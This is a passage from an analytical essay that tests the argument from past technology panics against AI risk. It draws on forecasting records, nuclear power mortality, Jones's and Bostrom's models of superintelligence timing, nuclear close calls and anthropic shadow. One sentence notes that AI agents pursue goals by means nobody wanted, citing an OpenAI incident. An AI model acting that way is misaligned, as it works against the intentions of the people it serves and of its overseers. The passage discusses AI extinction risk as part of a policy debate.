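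Coffee is also a poor example of a false alarm. Kings feared that people would plot against them in coffee houses, and Alexander notes that people did organise there before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. In the 2025 essay "The Doomers Were Right", algon33 extends this point to other well-known cases. Socrates said that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people now recite long poems by heart. Textile workers said that machines would take their work, and handloom weavers did lose theirs. algon33 also blames television and the internet for a decline in reading difficult books, but offers no evidence.

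The essay scores predictions generously, counting one as right if the change happened, even where people had said the change would ruin society. Its author accepts that the benefits of all these inventions outweighed the harms, at least by modern values, and that "new tech is always good" is not the worst rule of thumb. But the essay shows that most alarms combine a forecast with a judgement that the change is not worth having. Books did weaken memory, and hardly anyone would give them up. This supports the track-record premise but weakens the false-alarm premise, because someone can think past inventions were worth the harm they did without believing that the people who predicted the harm were mistaken.

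A more careful argument from past panics can survive these objections. For a person who knows nothing else about a new warning, a long list of failed alarms is a reason to start with some doubt, even if nobody knows exactly how often such warnings fail. Ehrlich, for example, was badly wrong even though he was a respected scientist with numbers and a clear mechanism.

Suppose that 10% of the technologies people warn about turn out to do serious harm, compared with 1% of those nobody warns about. Doubt is then the right starting point, since nine warnings in ten are wrong. But serious harm is still ten times as likely when there is a warning, so the warning is worth investigating. For CFCs in 1974, that meant measuring chlorine in the stratosphere. Once people have evidence about the particular case, the record of past warnings should matter much less.

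### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters can be judged on their past predictions about AI itself. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) argues that the people who treat AI as hype and a bubble sound reasonable but have been wrong for ten years, while a second group, whose claims sound insane, has been right. He used to agree with the first group and now thinks people should listen to the second.

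Bregman's main example of a failed sceptic is Ed Zitron, a writer who in 2024 called generative AI a dead end that had peaked. Bregman reports that 25 of the 26 Zitron predictions that Luu reviewed were wrong. Luu's review seems fair. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read the original posts, and excluded predictions that couldn't be tested. He also dropped the popular charge that Zitron had predicted OpenAI's collapse, because Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. Zitron also wrote that Google should fire its chief executive for aiming for 500 million users of its Gemini chatbot, which then reached 750 million.

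But Zitron is only one person, and an easy one to criticize. Luu had earlier reviewed well-known futurists and found them just as unreliable in the other direction. Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011, claims that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Luu reviewed the same predictions and put the figure at 7%.

On the other side, Bregman relies on Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote an essay in 2021 about what AI would look like in 2026. He correctly expected that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots and that AI agents would carry out tasks on the web. Bregman's source for this, Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, is Kokotajlo's own assessment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the essay but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024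 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. Alexander, who wrote that account, is a co-author of Kokotajlo's later work, so neither review is independent. Still, the forecast was impressive for 2021.

Bregman's most striking claim, that the world is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, is accurate for only one measure. Kokotajlo and others published that scenario, which ends with AI killing most of humanity, in April 2025. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*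 that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), a level reached five months later in the scenario. The same calculation gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4 across METR's range. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, a co-author of the update whose forecast was the most aggressive on the team, had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

On a broader set of measures, AI has progressed more slowly than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and later at 75%. They had expected the best model to score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. But revenue grew faster than they had predicted. Bregman also says critics dismissed the scenario as science fiction, but Gary Marcus, the critic he cites, calls it "a conceivable scenario"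 in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*.

Larger comparisons give better evidence for Bregman. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the past eighteen months. The public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

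An earlier tournament had a similar result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it the most.

People who warn about AI have made bad forecasts too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions. Two of the misses, Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists and Amodei's about code, are also on Huang's list. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is not a base rate, and neither is the count of 88 false alarms.

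Nearly all of these forecasts concern how capable AI would become. A good record on that question is evidence that very powerful systems will arrive soon, but it does not show that the same people are right about what the systems will do. Molina and Rowland had a tested mechanism for ozone loss before anyone saw the ozone hole. People who warn about AI have something weaker than a tested mechanism. They predict that agents will pursue goals by means nobody wanted, and the OpenAI incident bore this out on a small scale.

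Bregman's two groups also leave out people who use the argument from technological history. Andreessen, for example, expects AI to matter as much as electricity and to be good for people. Zitron's mistakes are not evidence against that view, and Kokotajlo's successes support the part he and Andreessen agree on.

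## Nuclear power and the cost of refusing a technology

Companies kept selling leaded petrol after Henderson's warning, and this harmed millions of children. Governments can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a technology that would have saved lives. Nuclear power is the best-documented example, and it gives the cost-of-delay premise its strongest support. Germany and Japan shut down working reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the shutdowns may well have killed more people than the accident did.

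### Deaths per unit of electricity

Researchers compare sources of electricity by the number of deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. A large reactor produces about 8 TWh a year. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, used these estimates, which come from an analysis of Europe:

| Source | Deaths per TWh | Range | Deaths per year at 8 TWh |
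| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 28.7 | 7–114 | 229 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 | 0.7–11 | 23 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | not given | 0.6 |

The estimates include accidents and pollution at every stage, from mining the fuel to disposing of the waste. Nobody can trace most coal deaths to a particular power station, because air pollution kills mainly by making heart and lung disease more common. Researchers instead estimate how much pollution a plant emits and how many people breathe it, then apply the extra risk of death that health studies have found at that level of exposure. The result for coal could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

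The nuclear figure is mostly a calculation too. It assumes that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, so tiny doses spread over millions of people add up to many deaths. On that assumption, nuclear power killed about 4,900 people between 1971 and 2009. Kharecha and Hansen think this may be far too high, because a UN committee could firmly attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. But hardly any of the deaths counted against coal could be firmly attributed to it either.

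Nuclear power would still be safer than gas and nearly thirty times safer than coal even if Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, far more than official projections. Reactors produced roughly 66,000 TWh over those 39 years, so that toll would add about 0.9 deaths per TWh. Regulators deserve some of the credit for nuclear power's safety because they required strong containment buildings around Western reactors, which Chernobyl's reactor did not have.

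### What would have replaced the reactors

Kharecha and Hansen calculated how many more people would have died between 1971 and 2009 if fossil fuels had produced the electricity that came from nuclear power. They assumed that coal plants, which also run steadily, would have replaced the reactors that ran most steadily, and that gas would have replaced the rest. Worldwide, this came to 95% coal and 5% gas. They multiplied the electricity by the deaths per TWh for each fuel, subtracted the deaths from nuclear power, and concluded that reactors had prevented about 1.84 million deaths. For 2000 to 2009, they estimated 76,000 prevented deaths a year, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000.

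The total depends almost entirely on how much coal would have been burned in place of nuclear power. If the replacement had been half coal and half gas, the estimate falls to about a million deaths prevented, and with gas alone to about 180,000. It could be lower still if people had used less electricity or built more dams instead. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues made similar criticisms of the study. In a published response, Kharecha and Hansen denied presenting nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels or picking the worst estimates for coal.

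Their assumption is reasonable for most of the period, when wind and solar power barely existed, but much weaker for the future. They estimate that nuclear power could prevent between 420,000 and 7 million more deaths by 2050, but they call these upper limits because renewables could replace some of the reactors. The harm from refusing a technology depends on the next best option, and the next best option to nuclear power has become much cleaner.

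### Closures in Germany and Japan

In early 2011, Germany's seventeen reactors produced roughly a quarter of its electricity. Germany closed eight of them within months of Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the ten closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced with and without the phase-out. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

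The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths. The benefits, mainly a lower risk of accidents and less waste, came to at most $2 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. In the published version (2022), Jarvis and colleagues lowered their cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year but still found that the cost far exceeded any plausible benefit.

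Defenders of the phase-out can point out that German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while the country more than doubled its renewable capacity. But if the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead. This assumes that Germany would have built as many wind and solar farms without the phase-out, which it probably would have, although the same political movement campaigned for both renewables and the phase-out.

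After the Fukushima accident, all of Japan's reactors stopped and power companies burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people responded by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather. Human Progress' *How Many Lives Are Lost Due to the Precautionary Principle* reports their estimate of 1,280 deaths in four years. For comparison, Neidell and colleagues cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

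In a 2019 paper, Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. For the four years, that is true only if the results from the places they studied apply to the whole country, and the abstract of the version they published in 2021 omits the comparison. The 1,280 deaths do not include any from the extra air pollution, so the shutdown's full toll was probably higher, but the government could have prevented some of the deaths by subsidising heating. Most of the deaths from the accident came from the evacuation, and if officials moved more people than necessary, some of those deaths also resulted from too much caution.

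### Deaths from slowing AI

Andreessen makes the same argument about AI in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes, as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*. In one passage, he calls preventable deaths a form of murder and lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix.

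Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and objected that AI could also end lives. The first objection is only partly fair. Slowing development of the most powerful general models would spare specialised tools such as programs that read X-rays, but scientists increasingly use the general models too, so some treatments would probably be delayed. The second is more serious. Kharecha and Hansen subtracted the deaths that reactors caused from the deaths that reactors prevented, but Andreessen does not subtract the deaths that AI could cause.

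A rough calculation can weigh the deaths caused by delaying AI against the risk of a disaster. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then mean 62 million more deaths. If the disaster would kill everyone, the delay would save more lives than it lost as long as it lowered the probability of that disaster by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

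### Jones's model of growth and extinction

AI could also make people much richer, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has worked out how much risk of extinction that would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but that each year of using it carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, *T*. Consumption per person then grows from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics simple, he treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once. If *u*(*c*) is the well-being a person gets from consuming *c* a year, and death counts as zero, society should choose *T* to maximise

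e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

The answer depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption, a ratio Jones calls *v*(*c*). Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so their ratio is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as *δ* × *v*(*c*) is less than *g*, and people should stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*.

Suppose *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%. A year of AI then adds 10% to consumption. With *v* at 6, the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, so starting to use AI is worthwhile. As people get richer they have more to lose, and they should stop when *v* reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain. If *δ* is 2%, the loss is 12% from the outset, so they should never start. Jones says both values of *δ* are "completely made up".

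How long it takes *v* to rise from 6 to 10 depends on *γ*, which economists call risk aversion. It measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being cannot rise above a certain level, however rich people become. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

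Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently speeds up growth from 2% to 10% a year. The highest probability of extinction worth accepting is:

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because well-being is already fairly close to its upper limit. Halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, justifies a much larger risk. Extra years of life are not subject to that limit, and years of life are also what extinction would take away. In Jones's simplest example, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies up to a 50% chance of extinction, because a 50% chance of living twice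 as long gives the same expected number of years.

Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives, because later generations would live longer too. Andreessen's appeal to lives saved is therefore a better argument than an appeal to wealth, but it holds only if AI delivers very large medical gains that people could not get more safely.

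Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer, and says a delay may be best if it would. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found cases in which people should pause.

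### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom makes waiting the main question. He is best known for warning about existential risk, but his 2026 paper mostly favours moving quickly. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the probability that it kills everyone instead. Launching it immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

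(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next assumes that safety research lowers the risk every year. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But if one person in 40 dies during that year, 2.5% of people lose what would have been an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of 2 points. The two sides nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months. The general formula is

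*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. With 5%, it is zero.

The death rate in this calculation is too high. Bostrom turned 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 0.75%. Most people alive today will not die for decades, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than he assumes. With 0.75% in the formula, the best wait for a starting risk of 20% is about eleven years instead of eight months, though it would be slightly shorter if the formula accounted for aging. With a starting risk of 5%, launching immediately is still best.

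In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that system exists, then pausing, often for months or a few years, before using it widely. Amodei gives a similar reason for thinking that a delay would achieve more now than in 2023.

All these results count only the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom chose this restriction deliberately. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that it is the correct view, only that it may be part of one. In a 2003 paper, he had argued that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the restriction. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also doubts that most people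 would accept anything like these odds in return for a very long life, and he thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A critic in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked readers to suppose that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, though people now alive would lose none of the years that Bostrom counts. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on current citizens than on future ones. That is true, but governments can care less about future people and still care about them.

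### Accidents that end and losses that don't

A reactor accident can be terrible, but its damage is limited. Chernobyl forced about 350,000 people from their homes, but nobody expects a reactor accident to cause human extinction. Hundreds of reactors have run for decades, so researchers can estimate how often accidents happen and how much harm they cause. The main exception is the risk that civilian programmes help countries build nuclear weapons, which Kharecha and Hansen left out of their analysis because it was too uncertain to measure.

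Refusing nuclear power is also a bounded mistake. Germany got its electricity from other power stations and could reverse the policy by building new reactors, though that would not undo the 1,100 deaths a year. Because a country can recover from either mistake, it makes sense to compare the expected deaths from each and choose the option with fewer.

If AI caused human extinction, nobody could correct the mistake, and the loss would include everyone who would otherwise have been born. If humanity would have lasted another 10,000 years, with 10 billion births a century, extinction would prevent a trillion lives. If those lives count as much as lives saved today, a delay that led to 62 million deaths would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about one in 16,000. For people who give future lives no weight, the threshold remains 0.75 percentage points. On either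 view, the answer depends on how likely extinction is and how much a delay would reduce that probability, and we can't get either number from the history of nuclear power.

### Delay and abandonment

A slowdown would forgo AI's benefits only for the length of the delay, but its opponents often describe it as though it meant giving up AI and all its future benefits. Bostrom's limit of 97% applies to people who would never build superintelligence, a position hardly anyone holds. He notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite worldwide ban, seem to favour building it eventually.

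Still, a delay can turn into abandonment. In March 2011 the German government took eight older reactors offline for testing. By May it had decided to phase out nuclear power, and those eight never restarted. Japan stopped all its reactors but has been restarting some since 2015 under stricter safety rules. In the United States, regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012 even though no law forbade them, partly because of fear and partly because reactors were expensive and demand for electricity grew slowly.

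Bostrom worries that a pause in AI could become permanent in the same way, because every year there might be a good reason to wait one more. He also warns that during a temporary pause, development might move to less careful countries or to military programmes, and that if computers kept improving, AI could advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. These are reasons to design a delay carefully and to count its risks when estimating how much safer it would make people.

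Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He thinks that lead is only a few months, so the pause would also be short. An international ban could last much longer, but it would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. Governments could instead allow a system to be developed once it met agreed safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better than a ban in theory, but that the standards could be hard to write precisely enough.

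## Nuclear weapons and what a record of survival proves

Civilian reactors have run long enough for researchers to estimate how often they fail. Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war that way, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Some people take the 81 years since then as proof that the early fears were exaggerated, while others think the world has been lucky. The same disagreement arises about technology in general, since humanity has survived everything it has invented so far.

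### Restraint since 1945

According to Avey (2023), many people at the start of the nuclear age feared that nuclear war would soon follow unless governments banned the bomb or put it under international control. Governments did neither, but they held the technology back by limiting nuclear tests and, in 1968, opening a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for signature. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

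Defense Priorities, an American think tank, attributes the absence of nuclear war to fear of retaliation and to a taboo that has made using the weapons seem unthinkable. The bomb may also have helped prevent conventional wars, which Avey notes have been very rare between nuclear-armed states. If it prevented a third world war, it may have saved more lives than it took. But the bomb is a poor precedent for adopting a technology quickly, because most countries never built it and those that have it try not to use it.

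### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships near Cuba surrounded a Soviet diesel submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. They dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow a few days earlier, but the crew could not easily tell practice charges from real ones.

The best-known account is the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the head of the radio-intercept team on board. The batteries were almost empty, the compartments had reached 45–50 °C, and men were fainting from the bad air. After about four hours the captain, Valentin Savitsky, unable to reach Moscow, lost his temper and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted. He then consulted two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov,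 the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

Peace News compares this with the memories of two other crew members, which the historian Serhii Plokhy used in his book *Nuclear Folly*. Both men agree that Savitsky gave the order underwater and changed his mind, but they also describe a second scare on the surface. An American plane flew over, firing tracer bullets and dropping dazzling flares for its cameras. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for the torpedo again. A signals officer got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight. During the delay, Arkhipov, who was still outside, saw an American destroyer signalling an apology and stopped the preparations.

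The accounts disagree even about who was stuck behind whom. In The Spectator's account, the signals officer was following Savitsky down, so the captain was already inside, but in The American Scholar's review of Plokhy's book, the officer was blocking Savitsky's way. When the National Security Archive (2022) published Arkhipov's only known public statement about the incident, it noted that none of the men who described the second order had witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov had witnessed it, but he left out his own part in his 1997 talk. He said only that a captain in that position might have dived by instinct and then assumed that the war had begun. He was angry that the story had come out and thought it defamed the navy, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

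Three crew members remembered an order to prepare the torpedo, and they were probably right. But more had to happen before a launch. The National Interest's *Exposed* points out that the warhead also needed preparation. Savitsky needed the consent of the political officer and, because the brigade officer Arkhipov happened to be on board, Arkhipov's too. On a submarine without a brigade officer, two men could have made the decision. Nobody knows how President Kennedy would have responded if a nuclear torpedo had destroyed American ships.

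### The alert of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. The count rose to five while Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that monitored the satellites (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). His job was to alert his superiors. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol 2000) explains that the timing was bad because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was organising a military exercise. But Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed these five. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile exhaust.

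Soviet commanders had planned their forces to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived, and they expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Petrov became famous as the man who saved the world on the assumption that they would have fired as soon as their satellites reported an attack. The computer had also sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. At least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed it, and one of them would very likely have recognised the mistake. At worst, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. That would have been dangerous if the Americans had noticed it and taken it as preparation for an attack.

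### How close the close calls were

Historians disagree about what such incidents show when taken together. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and rated them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful. Chatham House, a British institute, attributes much the same record to luck, with individuals often preventing disaster by disobeying protocol. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, disputes the idea that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution, and wants scholars to study luck seriously.

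Some arithmetic supports Tertrais, at least about the average incident. If each of his 49 cases had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%. At 1% each, it would have been 61%. So most of the incidents probably did not come very close to nuclear war, but a few could have. If only two of the 49 had each carried a one-in-three chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in both would still have been 44%.

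The list is also incomplete because, as Bennett notes, governments keep some close calls secret, so the known ones can at best set a lower limit on the risk. Finding another incident in the archives would raise the estimated risk only if historians could also say how likely it was to lead to war. That is hard to do for B-59, where they disagree about basic facts such as who was in the hatch.

### Mueller on failed predictions

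The political scientist John Mueller thinks the long peace discredits those who predicted nuclear war, and he expects fears about AI to prove wrong in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) appeared six days after Amodei's essay. It begins with a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. It then quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was heading for nuclear war because the international system was too unstable to last, and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." Mueller replies that this system has proved quite stable, and that the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous*, similarly suggests that the Cuban crisis may have been the last real threat of thermonuclear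 war.

Mueller is right about Morgenthau, who left no room for a peaceful outcome. A less confident forecaster would be harder to refute. If someone had said in 1979 that the risk was 3% a year, the 47 peaceful years since would still have had about a 24% chance. The prime minister was also partly right. The next war did come and killed tens of millions, although European civilisation survived.

Mueller complains that today's alarmists are more cagey than Morgenthau, because if they say AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and nothing happens, they can boast that they were 90% right. This is a fair complaint about any single forecast like that, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Surviving the decade wouldn't prove that the 10% estimate was too high.

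His explanation for the peace fits awkwardly with his conclusion. He agrees with a *New York Times* editorial of the same day that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint kept the peace, the history of nuclear weapons is an argument for restraining AI if it is dangerous. Some of that restraint, including Kennedy's, came from the alarm. Chemists could check that a warning about ozone had worked because the cause of the harm went away. Nuclear weapons have only partly gone away, and the 12,000 warheads that remain are enough for a catastrophe. The peace could therefore mean either that the danger was always small or that people have kept it in check.

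### What 81 years can show

Suppose nuclear war has the same probability, *r*, every year. The chance of 81 years in a row without one is then (1 − *r*)⁸¹. The table gives this chance for three values of *r*. It also gives the probability that someone should now assign to each value if they thought all three equally likely in 1945.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 peaceful years | Probability now, starting from one third | Chance of war in the next 81 years |
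| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 64% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 31% | 56% |
| 3% | 8% | 6% | 92% |

The third column shows each figure in the second divided by the sum of all three. The long peace is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 3%, and at a yearly risk of 10% it would have happened only about once in 5,000 tries. But it favours a risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about two to one, even though a 1% risk makes war more likely than not over the next 81 years.

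Averaged over all three possibilities, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 81 years is 27%, down from 52% in 1945 for the 81 years that followed. So the record should reassure people a good deal, but not nearly enough for them to stop worrying. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, a risk of just 0.35% a year means 3.5 million expected deaths a year, and a world with that risk would still have about a three in four chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war.

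The risk has not been constant. It was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995, and it could rise again if more countries build the bomb or treaties lapse. The record is evidence of the average risk in the past, under the governments and weapons of the time.

### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Some disasters would have left nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was. In their simple model, a catastrophe happens during some period with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*.

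In their example, *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, and the catastrophe is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba in Sumatra, which may have nearly wiped out humanity about 74,000 years ago. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive it on only 50. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have had an eruption, which is 9%. Historians on those planets who counted eruptions would therefore put the risk at 9% on average, when it was really 50%. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio of the true risk to the apparent one the overconfidence parameter, η:

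η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*.

Here η is 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, η grows without limit, so the paper concludes that history can give no confidence about the probability of an event that would certainly kill everyone. The paper applies this mainly to natural hazards such as asteroids and eruptions, and says it is generally difficult to learn about human-made risks from the distant past.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the supposed bias is a mistake. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out that people who are unsure about the risk learn something from being alive. The effect is easiest to see with a second group of planets. Suppose 1,000 planets are risky, as before, and another 1,000 are safe, with only a 1% chance of the eruption:

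| | Risky planets | Safe planets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No eruption | 500 | 990 |
| Eruption, some people survive | 50 | 1 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 9 |

Before learning anything, a person should think there is a 50% chance that their planet is risky. People exist on 550 risky planets and 991 safe ones, so being alive lowers that chance to 36%. Learning that there has been no eruption lowers it only slightly further, to 34%, because having had no eruption is nearly as common among inhabited risky planets (91%) as among inhabited safe ones (99.9%).

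If the eruptions had been harmless, the planets without one would still be the same 500 risky ones and 990 safe ones, so the answer would again be 34%. The two effects cancel out exactly, and the fact that an eruption can kill all the observers makes no difference to what people should conclude from not having seen one. In Thomas's view, earlier writers focused on how little survivors can learn from the absence of past disasters and forgot what they had already learned from surviving. Someone who made that mistake here would put the chance that the planet is risky at 48%. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post by Toby Crisford, had also argued against correcting for the supposed bias.

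Thomas's argument is convincing, though there are technical ways to resist it. When Rose (2024) posted *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* to an online forum, a commenter called Trammell worked through a case in which the yearly risk is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After one safe year, both main theories of how to reason about one's own existence lower the probability of the higher risk to about 36%, just as they would for the risk of rain after a dry year. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, showed that with two planets one of the theories gives 38.5% instead. He thinks that theory is unreasonable, and the difference is small anyway.

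Trammell suggests that the older argument contains a simpler truth, which is that an event can have a probability above zero even if it has never happened. This applies to a first rainstorm as much as to a first extinction. People should start with a reasonable estimate and lower it the longer the event doesn't happen. So critics of the argument from technological history need to do more than point out that only survivors can look back. Survival is evidence that the risk is low, but a short record is weak evidence, whether or not the event would have left anyone alive to observe it.

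Nuclear war is a poor example of the shadow in any case, because many people would probably survive it. Even in estimates where smoke blocks the sun and famine kills more than five billion people, over a billion survive. If *P* is 0.5 and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving such a war, η is only 1.03, so the record is almost unbiased even on the older view. If there had been a nuclear war in 1962 or 1983, people would very likely be alive today who knew about it, so the shadow could hide only the rare war that killed everyone.

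### Laplace's rule and the choice of cases

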